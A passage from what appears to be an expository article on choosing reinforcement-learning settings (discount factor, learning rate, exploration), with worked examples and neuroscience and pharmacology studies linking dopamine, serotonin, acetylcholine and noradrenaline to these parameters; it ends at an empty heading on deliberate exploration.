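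Their explanation is overfitting. With a known reward function and γ = 0, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), however wrong the model is about where actions lead. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could be optimal. With that many candidates and little data, a planner will tend to pick a policy that fits the noise in its sample.

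Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the loss, which is the sum of two parts. The first is the largest possible reward times the gap between the two effective horizons, so it favours a long planning horizon. The second grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling the horizon takes at least sixteen times as much data to keep this part from growing. The bound is too loose to yield a number for γ. With a true γ of 0.99 and a planning γ of 0.95, the first part alone is 80 times the largest reward, and no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. But in simulations on random 10-state environments, the best planning γ was below the true one and rose with more data, as the bound suggests. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated that result and found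 that the set of possibly optimal policies grows gradually with γ, so small adjustments are useful.

In a finite environment, there is also a point beyond which raising γ does not improve the agent's behaviour, even with perfect knowledge. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this point the Blackwell discount factor. If the agent's actions do not influence the next state, as in a recommender system whose suggestions have no bearing on later ones, γ = 0 is enough. Their analysis also suggests that shorter horizons can help when the agent sees only part of the environment's state, as is normal outside simulations.

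A model's one-step prediction accuracy may be a poor guide to how far ahead an agent should plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) is a reproduction study of a system that learns to predict its surroundings and plans with those predictions. Of three saved versions of the model, the one that predicted the next step best was the worst at reaching distant goals. Three versions are too few to show why, and they also differed in how much context they received. Testing the planner at the distance it will have to cover is safer than relying on one-step accuracy.

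When γ is too high during training, value estimates tend to keep drifting long after behaviour has settled, and runs that differ only in random seed tend to vary widely. The sign is clearer in a planner, where the return predicted in its own model keeps improving as γ rises, while the return earned in the real environment peaks and then falls.

### What a low γ costs

A low γ makes learning fast and smooth, so its failures are easier to miss. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and has to reach 5, where costs stop. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the direct route costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If the agent keeps pushing against the wall at 0 instead, it stays there and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever.

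Without discounting, the direct route's total penalty of 15 is better than a penalty of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the endless penalty adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the direct route's adds up to 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4 + 0.6561 × 5 = 11.4, so the optimal policy is never to leave. The agent sets off only if γ is above about 0.916. Because the goal is five steps away, the rule γ = 1 − 1/n gives 0.8, and the agent would fail even if its training went exactly as the equations require. The rule depends only on the distance to the goal, not on the penalties along the way or how small the penalty is for staying put.

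When γ is too low, total reward levels off early at whatever a nearby reward or a harmless loop provides. Prediction errors are small by then, and the learning curve looks normal. If the agent has reached the distant goal several times by chance and the value of its starting state is still close to zero, γ is a likely cause, though a short eligibility trace or a pessimistic estimate of success would look much the same. Retraining with twice the horizon is an easy way to test whether γ is responsible.

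However, raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, the agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or follow a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to choose the path, and above it, the later loss carries too much weight. A designer who finds the same behaviour at two values of γ therefore can't assume that the values in between produce it too.

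### Discounting as a guess about risk

Schweighofer and Doya compare discounting to a constant risk of dying, with γᵗ as the chance of surviving for t steps. When the risk is real and known, γ can be calculated instead of tuned. An agent that will face a 0.5% chance of permanent breakdown at every step should use γ = 0.995. If its training already includes the breakdowns, though, discounting for them as well counts the same risk twice.

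Usually nobody knows the risk exactly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on an argument by Peter Sozou from 1998 about what an agent should do then. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time. For a known λ, the probability of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), which is γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose the agent knows only that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are more likely than high ones. The chance of surviving is the average over all possible values of λ:

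s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists have often fitted to the choices of people, pigeons and rats. It falls quickly at first and then flattens, because an agent that has survived for a long time is probably in a safe environment. With k = 0.05, a reward 100 steps away keeps 1/6 of its weight, compared with 0.7% under a fixed hazard of 0.05. Offered 1 now or 10 after 100 steps, an agent that is uncertain about the hazard values the later reward at 1.67 and waits. An agent that is sure the hazard equals its average of 0.05 values the later reward at 0.07 and takes the 1 now.

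Hyperbolic discounting is often considered irrational because it can reverse preferences. With the same k, an agent prefers 10 now to 15 in 20 steps, which is worth 7.5. If both rewards are delayed by another 100 steps, they are worth 1.67 and 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. If it applies the original curve again after those 100 steps, it will take the 10 instead. An agent that learns from having survived would still wait, because its average estimate of the hazard would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.05/6, making the 15 worth 12.9. The reversal comes from resetting the hazard estimate to its original value, which makes sense only if the hazard has changed in the meantime.

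The standard update for V works only with exponential discounting, because it multiplies value by the same γ for each further step. But a hyperbola is a mixture of exponentials. Averaging γᵗ evenly over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives 1/(1 + t), and other weightings give other curves. An agent can therefore learn several ordinary value estimates in parallel, each with its own γ, and take their weighted sum when it has to choose.

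### Several horizons in the brain

Estimating value at several discount factors also gives an agent information that no single estimate contains. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after 5 steps and a reward of 2.87 after 15 steps both have a value of 0.59, so the agent can't tell them apart. At γ = 0.99, their values are 0.95 and 2.47. For a reward t steps away, the second estimate is 1.1ᵗ times the first, whatever the size of the reward, so the agent can work out the delay from the ratio and then the size.

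*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) explored the advantage of learning with several discount factors in four simulated tasks. Each used a track of 15 states, with one main reward whose size and position changed between episodes. In each episode, the agent learned the value of the starting cue with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and a separate network used those values to perform the task. In the first task, the network had to predict when the reward would come, regardless of its size. In the second, it had to calculate the cue's hyperbolic value. In the third, it had to predict the reward's timing before the values were fully learned. This is possible because partly learned values are all too low by a similar proportion, so their ratios stay roughly the same. In the fourth, small random rewards were scattered along the track, and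 the network had to estimate the cue's true value after a single run. A short horizon filters out this noise when the main reward is near, but a distant reward can be detected only with a long horizon.

For comparison, the network received three copies of a value learned with one discount factor, which gave it the same number of inputs but less information. It did better with values learned over several horizons. These tasks show that another system can use the additional information, but not that an agent will use it to act better, since the network only produced reports and chose no actions along the track.

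The group then looked for the same arrangement in mice. Eight mice learned to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, depending on the odour, and the group analysed 50 dopamine neurons. On average, the burst of firing after the odour was smaller for longer delays, as it should be under the prediction-error account. But the neurons varied widely, with some responding strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay and others responding only gradually less as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted single neurons better than a hyperbolic one did, with a mean discount factor of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron with the mean discount factor gives a reward 3.75 seconds away 11% of its full weight. That weight ranges from 2% for a neuron one standard deviation below the mean to 38% for a neuron one standard deviation above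 it.

Masset and colleagues could reconstruct the delay from the population's response to the odour, and for the three longer delays they did so more accurately than a model with a single discount factor. In a second task, which gave them an independent measurement, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and got water at the end. Dopamine activity ramped up in some neurons and down in others, and different discount factors can explain both. If value grows by 10% per step on the way to the reward, a neuron whose discount factor exactly offsets that growth registers no error. A higher γ produces positive errors, and a lower γ produces negative ones.

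The study recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day, and their discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This is good evidence that the differences in discounting come partly from the neurons themselves, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The discounting of a mouse's neurons also did not correlate with its behaviour, measured by how steeply its anticipatory licking fell with delay.

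A companion study from another laboratory, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), found similar diversity and some flexibility, and extended the idea to the size of rewards as well as their timing. The doctoral thesis behind the project, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024), covers 43 dopamine neurons in six mice, with delays from 0 to 6 seconds. On trials when the mice began licking early, the researchers decoded a shorter delay from the neurons, so here the population's timing did track behaviour.

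Late in each session, the experimenters removed either the longest delay or the shortest. According to the supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, discount factors fell when the longest delay was removed (one-tailed p = 0.04) but did not rise significantly when the shortest was (p = 0.3). The fall fits the theory that a limited number of neurons should concentrate on the delays that occur, but the predicted rise is still unconfirmed. A shift in discount factors is compatible with the correlation that Masset's group found, since neurons can keep roughly the same order from patient to impatient while the whole range shifts.

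It is less clear where in the brain the different horizons are located. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found the longest horizons in the lower part of the striatum and the shortest in the upper outer part. Tanaka's map from human brain scans showed the opposite pattern, with short horizons at the bottom.

If dopamine neurons have many discount factors, no other neuromodulator can be setting a single γ for all of them. Serotonin might still influence how much weight each time horizon gets, which Masset's group lists as an open question.

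### Agents with several horizons

Engineers had tried the same design before neuroscientists found it in neurons. Fedus and colleagues first tested it on a toy problem in which an agent picks one of several paths. Path i gives a reward of i at the end but is i² steps long, and the agent may die on the way at a rate that varies between episodes. When the agent correctly assumed that this rate followed an exponential distribution, its mixture of estimates predicted the value of each path almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ they tried. When the true distribution was uniform instead, most of the advantage disappeared, with errors of 0.235 for the mixture and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

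They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and it improved the score in 14 of 19 games. A control version that learned the same set of values but used only one of them to choose actions did about equally well, so choosing actions hyperbolically contributed little. The gain seems to have come from having to predict rewards over many horizons, which forced the network to learn more useful features of the game. A designer can get that benefit by adding a few outputs to the network, while still using a conventional γ to choose actions.

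Later agents were designed to select among horizons as they learn. DeepMind's Agent57 picked from a fixed set of discount factors during training, while Samiei and colleagues mix ten discount factors with weights that depend on the agent's state. An undiscounted prediction error trains the weights, so the mixture should come to favour whichever horizons best predict the total reward. They tested the agent on three grid-world tasks in sequence. In the first two, the weights in most runs moved towards discount factors that had done well when used alone. In the third, five runs settled mainly on poor ones. The agent still collected the main reward every time, but it collected the remaining small rewards less reliably.

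The method removes the need to choose a single γ by hand, but the experimenters still reset exploration at each change of task and chose a starting learning rate for each task, from 0.001 to 0.1. The problem would be harder for an agent that had to detect task changes itself.

### Charging for time instead of discounting

Discounting is one way to keep an endless sum of rewards finite. Another is to maximise the average reward per step, r̄. The prediction error then has no γ:

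δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

At every step, the agent gives up r̄, the reward it would normally have earned in that time. If it must choose between 1 now and 10 after 100 steps, waiting brings 9 more, so waiting is better only if the agent would otherwise earn less than 0.09 per step. The agent should keep taking the 1 if it is offered at every step, and wait for the 10 if there is nothing else to do. A discounted agent can reach the same answers, but only if its V includes those other opportunities and its γ is high enough for them to matter.

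Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan proposed in 2007 that tonic dopamine represents r̄, and so the reward an animal forgoes per unit of time. In their model, an animal chooses how fast to act as well as what to do. If acting within a time τ takes effort C/τ and forgoes reward r̄τ, the total loss, C/τ + r̄τ, is smallest at τ = √(C/r̄). When rewards become four times as frequent, the animal should take half as long over each action, even actions unrelated to the extra reward. This fits the sluggishness of animals with little dopamine. The model also gives dopamine a role in how animals treat delay, separate from its role in learning, which Doya's table does not include.

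For an agent that repeats the same job, r̄ is often closer to what its owner wants than any discounted sum, but an agent that optimises r̄ can still miss its goal. In the six-position example, suppose the agent returns to the start each time it reaches position 5, which takes one more step. The round trip costs 15 over 6 steps, or 2.5 per step, while standing at the wall costs 1 per step, so an agent that minimises average cost stays at the wall. According to Georgiev and colleagues' analysis, the designer has to add a bonus for reaching the goal. In this example the bonus must be more than 9. The designer therefore has to set a bonus instead of γ, and in tasks with several routes, too large a bonus can make the agent prefer a shorter route that costs more.

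Average-reward learning also has less supporting theory and software than discounted learning, although researchers are still developing it. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the error from planning only a limited number of steps ahead shrinks geometrically as that number grows. A planner could then stop at a finite depth without using a discount factor.

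### What sets the horizon for language models

Most published methods for training language models with reinforcement learning set the discount factor γ to 1. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 reasoning model, normally applies the score for a complete answer equally to every token in it, which has the same effect as setting γ to 1. Leading companies disclose little about their current settings.

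If a grader scores an answer after 5,000 tokens, γ = 0.99 would leave the first token with about 10⁻²² of the credit. Matching the rule-of-thumb horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to the answer's length would require γ = 0.9998. Because every episode ends, the sum of rewards is finite without discounting, and a correct answer is rarely better for coming a few tokens sooner. Where length matters, designers can penalise it directly.

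With γ at 1, the horizon is the end of the episode. The token limit, the number of tool calls or conversation turns, and when the grader gives its score determine which consequences can affect training, and anything later has zero weight. Developers who move from single answers to tasks with hundreds of actions therefore lengthen the horizon without changing γ, which can affect a model's goals as well as its performance. Within the episode, methods that use an eligibility trace can still shorten the reach of a late reward. A common trace setting of 0.95 per token leaves 0.6% of the reward's direct weight after 100 tokens, so earlier tokens get proper credit only if the learned value estimates pass it back.

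## Setting how fast an agent learns

An agent that learns quickly also forgets quickly, because each correction overwrites part of what it learned before. The learning rate α controls this trade-off. If an agent predicts a single quantity, such as the payoff of one action, each update replaces its estimate with (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the latest outcome. An outcome from k steps before the latest therefore has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. At α = 0.1, the latest outcome counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and the last ten together for 65%.

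The rule that α should be about 1/N comes from the ordinary average. After n outcomes, the average equals the previous average plus 1/n times the difference between the newest outcome and the previous average. An agent that sets α to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on therefore gives all its outcomes equal weight. If it stops lowering α at 1/N, older outcomes start to count less than newer ones, and the weighted average age of its outcomes settles at N − 1 steps.

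Suppose the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.1, the estimate varies around a constant true value with a standard deviation of 0.23, but after a sudden change the agent needs 22 outcomes to close 90% of the gap. Raising α to 0.5 reduces this to four outcomes but increases the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.58. The same trade-off applies to neural networks, but their learning rate multiplies a gradient instead of a simple error, so 1/N does not give a usable learning rate for them.

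### Tracking something that drifts

If the designer knows how noisy the outcomes are and how fast the true value drifts, there is an exact answer. Let the true value move at each step by a random amount with variance q, and let each outcome equal the true value plus noise with variance r. Just before an outcome arrives, the agent's estimate has an error with variance P. An update with rate α leaves (1 − α) of that error and adds α times the noise, so the new error has variance

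(1 − α)²P + α²r

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to α is zero, which gives

α = P / (P + r)

Engineers call this the Kalman gain, after Rudolf Kalman, who published the method in 1960. The learning rate should be high when the estimate is uncertain (large P) and low when outcomes are noisy (large r). After the update the error variance is αr, and drift then adds q, so the next P is αr + q. With repeated updates, α settles at a value where α²/(1 − α) = q/r. The table gives that value for r = 1, with the average squared error just after each update.

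| Drift variance per step | Best steady α | Error at best α | Error at α = 0.1 | Error at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 0.67 |

For slow drift, the best α is close to the standard deviation of the drift divided by that of the noise. The agent can tolerate small mistakes in α. At a drift variance of 0.01, doubling or halving the best value raises the squared error by about 30%. A large mistake raises the error much more. At a drift variance of 1, an agent with α = 0.1 does worse than one that takes the latest outcome as its estimate, which has a squared error of 1.

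A new agent should start with a gain above these steady values, because it knows little and P is large. The gain then falls to the steady value and stays there if there is drift, or keeps shrinking as in the ordinary average if there is none.

Animals adjust their learning rates in both directions the formula prescribes. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that rats' learning rates depend on how uncertain they are about an action's value. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* reports that people's learning rates are higher when rewards vary less.

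However, the Kalman gain depends only on q and r, not on the agent's errors. It suits a value that drifts steadily, but not one that stays constant for 200 steps and then jumps.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

To detect an abrupt change in its environment, an agent must decide whether a surprising outcome was bad luck or a sign that the world has changed. Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* that two neuromodulators help the brain decide. In their theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which comes from the known unreliability of a cue, and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when an unannounced change makes events contradict what the animal has learned.

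Their example is a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a target. Arrows of one colour predict the target's side with a certain reliability, and the other colours are irrelevant. From time to time, the experimenter changes the colour and the reliability without warning. In the model, the level of acetylcholine (ACh) is the estimated probability that the trusted arrow points the wrong way, and the level of noradrenaline (NA) is the probability that the animal is trusting the wrong colour. The animal should conclude that the task has changed if

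NA > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the trusted arrow is normally wrong 1% of the time, a suspicion of 2% is enough. If it is normally wrong 30% of the time, the suspicion has to exceed 37.5%.

The learning rate depends on a count of how long the current situation has lasted. As the count grows, each trial changes the estimate of the arrow's reliability less. Deciding that the task has changed restarts the count, so a surge of noradrenaline should sharply raise the learning rate, which then declines again. High acetylcholine makes a restart less likely.

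Yu and Dayan simulated weakening either signal or both. With noradrenaline halved, the model detected one change late and missed the next. Its acetylcholine level gradually rose in the meantime, because it attributed its errors to an unreliable arrow. With acetylcholine halved, it repeatedly detected changes that had not happened. Halving both impaired performance less than halving either one alone.

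Rats given idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, learned faster that the useful cues in a maze had changed. But being quicker to suspect a change could hurt them in a maze that stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that noradrenaline speeds up learning in general.

The theory's prediction for acetylcholine is less clear. As Yu and Dayan acknowledge, their acetylcholine signal combines the animal's ignorance, which shrinks with experience, with randomness that experience can't remove. In the Kalman gain, ignorance is part of P and raises the learning rate, while randomness is r and lowers it. Doya's claim that more acetylcholine means a higher α therefore fits only if acetylcholine mainly reflects ignorance.

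The forum post *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)* collects evidence for Doya's version. For instance, people given scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine receptors, did worse on tasks that required storing new information, but not on tasks that required only recall. The post's author describes the post as a quick reading of the literature by a non-expert. The memory impairment is also weak evidence that ordinary changes in acetylcholine set α.

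### Drug tests in people

A better test is to block one chemical at a time while people learn something that keeps changing. Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, gave 128 volunteers a placebo or a drug that blocks certain receptors for noradrenaline (prazosin), acetylcholine (biperiden) or dopamine (haloperidol), and analysed data from 124 of them. On each of 1,200 trials, the volunteers saw one of four pictures and pressed a button. A probabilistic rule that changed every 50 trials determined which picture came next, and people who had learned the rule responded faster to likely pictures.

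The researchers fitted a model that separates how fast people update their beliefs about the rule from how fast they update their sense of how changeable it is. Biperiden slowed the updating of beliefs by 0.71 standard deviations compared with placebo, as Doya's proposal predicts, while haloperidol affected neither kind of learning. Prazosin did not change how fast people updated their beliefs, but it made them revise their sense of changeability faster, by 0.56 standard deviations, though this effect was not significant after correction for testing three drugs. The effect is also hard to reconcile with the idea that noradrenaline acts as an alarm, since blocking an alarm should make people react less to change.

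The acetylcholine result is stronger but has its own weakness. Marshall and colleagues inferred learning from response times, but biperiden also slowed people's responses in general and made their speed depend less on their beliefs.

Blocking noradrenaline can slow basic learning too. Lawson, Bisby and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty*, gave 40 volunteers either a placebo or 40 mg of propranolol. Propranolol blocks a different type of noradrenaline receptor from prazosin. A high or low tone predicted whether a face or a house would appear, and the odds changed over time. People on propranolol learned the odds more slowly (p = 0.04), but the drug did not significantly affect their beliefs about how changeable the odds were (p = 0.14). Average response times were the same in both groups, so drowsiness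 is an unlikely explanation. Blocking either acetylcholine or noradrenaline can therefore lower α, though noradrenaline's effect may depend on the receptor.

A study of a stimulant drug gives clearer evidence that the brain adjusts its learning rate to circumstances. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (2019), Cook, Swart and colleagues tested 102 people, each once on placebo and once on 20 mg of methylphenidate, which raises both dopamine and noradrenaline. The volunteers chose between two coloured boxes whose odds held for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and reversed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile ones. A good learner should use a higher α in the volatile phases, and the drug increased the difference in the volunteers' α between the two kinds of phase.

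The same pattern appeared in a simpler measure, which scores how closely people follow the rule of repeating a choice that won and dropping one that lost. An agent with α = 1 would follow it every time. On placebo, the score was 0.34 in stable phases and 0.41 in volatile ones. On methylphenidate, it was 0.29 and 0.42. The gap widened mostly because people reacted less when the odds were stable, although that drop alone fell just short of significance. Overall accuracy was 69% with and without the drug.

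In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) gave 94 people 20 mg of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers decided whether to gamble on symbols that won or lost 10 points, with odds that changed every 30 to 35 trials. In the fitted model, a number called eta determines how strongly a surprise raises the learning rate. The drug lowered eta from 0.30 to 0.24. Eta fell from 0.33 to 0.24 in people who had done poorly in an earlier drug-free session, but the drop was not significant in those who had done well.

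Poor performers had been overreacting to chance. Well after the odds changed, when their choices should have settled, their learning rate for the less predictable symbols still averaged 0.48. On the drug, it fell to 0.42, and their accuracy late in learning rose from 69% to 74%. The evidence that the drug affected the two groups differently is weaker (p = 0.08 for the difference between their changes in eta).

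These results are consistent with each other if the stimulants mainly reduce learning from outcomes that are surprising only by chance. Both drugs raise dopamine as well as noradrenaline, so neither study can separate the effects of dopamine and noradrenaline.

### Serotonin and dopamine also affect the rate

Doya's table gives serotonin the discount factor and dopamine the prediction error. Animal experiments suggest that both also influence how fast animals learn.

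In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) reanalysed data from mice that chose between two ports, one giving a reward with a probability of 0.4 and the other with a probability of 0.1. The better port changed every 50 to 150 trials. When mice chose again within about 7 seconds, they mostly repeated a rewarded choice and switched after an unrewarded one. After longer pauses, their choices reflected rewards over many trials. Stimulating serotonin neurons at an outcome raised the learning rate for that outcome, but the effect appeared only in choices made after long pauses.

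The mice seemed to use a fast and a slow learning process at the same time, and serotonin affected only the slow one. This result comes from four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons and four controls. If it holds, fitting a single learning rate α to all of an animal's choices can hide a change in learning.

*Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (Grossman, Bari and Cohen, 2022) linked serotonin to both kinds of uncertainty that Yu and Dayan had assigned to other chemicals. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts, and each spout's chance of giving water changed every 20 to 35 trials. The mice switched quickly when the better spout dropped from 90% to 10% and the other rose from 10% to 90%, but more slowly when the better spout had started at only 50%. A model with fixed learning rates could not reproduce this difference.

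The researchers propose that mice compare each error with the usual size of their errors. At a spout that gives one drop 90% of the time, a trained mouse expects 0.9 drops, and its errors have an average size of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A missing drop produces an error of size 0.9, which is 0.72 above average. At a spout that gives a drop 50% of the time, every error has size 0.5, so a missing drop produces an error of average size. In the model, expected uncertainty is a running average of error size, and unexpected uncertainty is the recent excess over that average. This excess raises the learning rate for disappointing outcomes.

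In the study's 2020 preprint, Grossman and colleagues report recording 66 serotonin neurons in four mice. Firing between trials varied with expected uncertainty in 35 of them, and activity at the outcome varied with unexpected uncertainty. Temporarily inhibiting serotonin neurons changed the mice's learning much as switching off the adjustable learning rate changed the model's. Matias, Lottem and colleagues had already found, in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (2017), that serotonin neurons respond to outcomes both better and worse than expected, as a signal of error size should.

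A spout that gives a reward 90% of the time is both more valuable and more predictable than one that does so 50% of the time, so the recordings alone are also consistent with the theory that serotonin forecasts value, which Grossman later helped develop. The inhibition experiment is better evidence that serotonin affects learning itself.

Dopamine's role is harder to test because α and δ enter the update only as the product αδ. Doubling the error has the same effect as doubling the learning rate when an outcome is better than expected. The effects differ when an outcome is worse than expected, because adding a positive error shrinks the downward update, while raising the learning rate enlarges it.

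*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) used this difference. Mice heard a tone, received sweetened water a second after it ended, and gradually learned to start licking early to collect the water sooner. In the paper's model, the mice learn from how quickly they collect the water compared with what they expect. Trials with early licking tend to turn out worse than expected, because expectations are already high, while trials without it tend to turn out better.

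The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. In five mice they did this only after early licking, and in six others only when there had been none. The five mice ended up licking early less than the other six (p = 0.002), as a higher learning rate would predict. If the added dopamine had acted as a positive error, it should have strengthened early licking in those five. Much stronger and longer stimulation reversed the effect and increased early licking.

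Stimulation that strong is common in the field, according to Coddington and colleagues, so some of the causal evidence that dopamine signals δ may come from unnaturally large bursts. Their model also produces larger dopamine responses to unexpected rewards without computing δ, so the classic recordings can't settle whether dopamine signals δ. However, their evidence comes from one task with small groups of mice, and dopamine may well both signal δ and set the learning rate.

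*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each cue-reward pairing was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice that had a tenth as many pairings in an hour would learn about ten times as much from each, so they would learn about the same amount overall. A standard agent uses the same learning rate α however far apart its rewards are.

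### Raising the rate when surprise exceeds noise

The biology supports raising α when errors are larger than known noise can explain and lowering it again when they return to normal, although it does not identify one chemical with α. An agent can do this by keeping a running average of the size of δ, as in the mouse model, and comparing its recent errors with that average. Lee and colleagues' agent, for example, estimates both kinds of uncertainty.

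The rule fails when the agent mistakes noise for change. Suppose it assumes a change whenever an action fails three times in a row. False alarms then occur about once every 1,100 attempts if the action normally succeeds 90% of the time, but about once every 51 attempts if it normally succeeds 70% of the time. Each one makes the agent discard good estimates. Kirschner and colleagues simulated a learner that assumed noise was always low. It mistook noisy stretches for change and became less accurate late in learning, much like the poor performers in their study.

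The opposite failure occurs if the noise estimate adapts too fast. After a real change, the large errors raise the running average until they no longer exceed it, and α falls before the agent has finished relearning. The designer therefore has to set another rate, so that the noise estimate moves more slowly than the signal that detects change.

The order of the errors helps distinguish noise from change. Successive errors tend to have the same sign after a real change, but pure noise produces no such pattern. In the drifting example, successive errors are uncorrelated when α is at its best value. With a drift variance of 1 and α = 0.1, which is too low, the correlation is about 0.74. With a drift variance of 0.01 and α = 0.5, which is too high, it is about −0.24, because the agent keeps overshooting and correcting itself. A designer can compute this correlation from logged errors without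 knowing q or r.

The check is less reliable in an agent with many states. δ then includes the estimated value of the next state, so errors can also grow or become correlated because the agent is still learning or has changed its policy. Noise may also differ between states, in which case a single average makes the noisy states look as if they keep changing.

### Slowing down as there is less to gain

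Even in a task that never changes, fast learning can be expensive. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, consider a network that earns reward for its performance throughout training but pays a cost of c times the square of its learning rate, which stands for effort, resources or instability. If it values all moments of training equally, the best rate at any time is

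α = √((final performance − current performance) / c)

Final performance is the level the network will reach by the end of training on this schedule. If final accuracy is 0.9 and c is 10, the rate should be 0.2 when accuracy is 0.5, 0.1 when it is 0.8, and zero when it reaches 0.9. On a plateau, the formula keeps the rate where it is instead of raising it. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, had found by numerical optimisation that effort early in training is worthwhile, and that longer horizons and less noisy tasks justify more effort.

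The formula needs only a rough forecast of final performance. In Njaradi and colleagues' simulations, it still beat the best fixed learning rate when the forecast was up to 20% too high or too low. The rate depends on measured performance, not elapsed time, so it would rise again if performance dropped, whether because the task changed or by chance. When the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits in small batches, the rate fluctuated with the noise in measured performance, but the schedule still did better than a fixed rate. Their derivation assumes that the task stays the same, so an agent in a changing task still needs a separate estimate of noise.

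## Setting how much an agent explores

The learning rate sets how much an agent learns from each outcome it sees, but the agent's choices determine which outcomes it sees. In *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, Beeler (2012) borrows Peter Dayan's example of a bee that lands first on a yellow flower and finds nectar. Blue flowers hold twice as much on average, but a bee that always returns to the best colour it knows will never discover this, whatever its learning rate α. An agent can explore randomly or deliberately, and these two kinds of exploration need different settings.

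### Exploring by chance

In the earlier softmax example, with actions worth 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, perhaps just by changing units, the values become 10 and 20, and the agent picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time at the same β. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap between the values, so how much an agent explores at a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

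A designer can work backwards instead. To make the agent pick the better of two actions with probability p, set

β = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (gap between the values)

To pick the better of two actions 90% of the time, an agent needs a β of 2.2 if their values differ by 1, and 0.22 if they differ by 10. The β needed also depends on the number of actions. With one action worth 2 and 99 others worth 1, an agent at β = 1 picks the best one less than 3% of the time, and needs a β of 6.8 to pick it 90% of the time.

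Changing the discount factor γ also changes the scale of the action values. Suppose the better of two actions earns an extra reward of 0.1 now and at every later step. Its value then exceeds the other's by 0.1/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. If β stays at 1, this increase in γ raises the probability of choosing the better action from 73% to nearly 100%. If the agent then gets stuck, the designer may blame the longer horizon when the cause is reduced exploration.

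The ε-greedy rule doesn't depend on the scale of the action values. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one it values most. But the random picks use nothing the agent has learned. Given actions worth 10, 9 and 0, an agent using softmax at β = 1 picks the second 27% of the time and the third about once in 30,000 choices. With ε-greedy at ε = 0.3, it picks the second and the third 10% of the time each.

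An agent using either rule is poor at finding rewards that require a long run of correct choices. If an agent has to choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, it will succeed about once in a million attempts by choosing purely at random.

### Exploring on purpose

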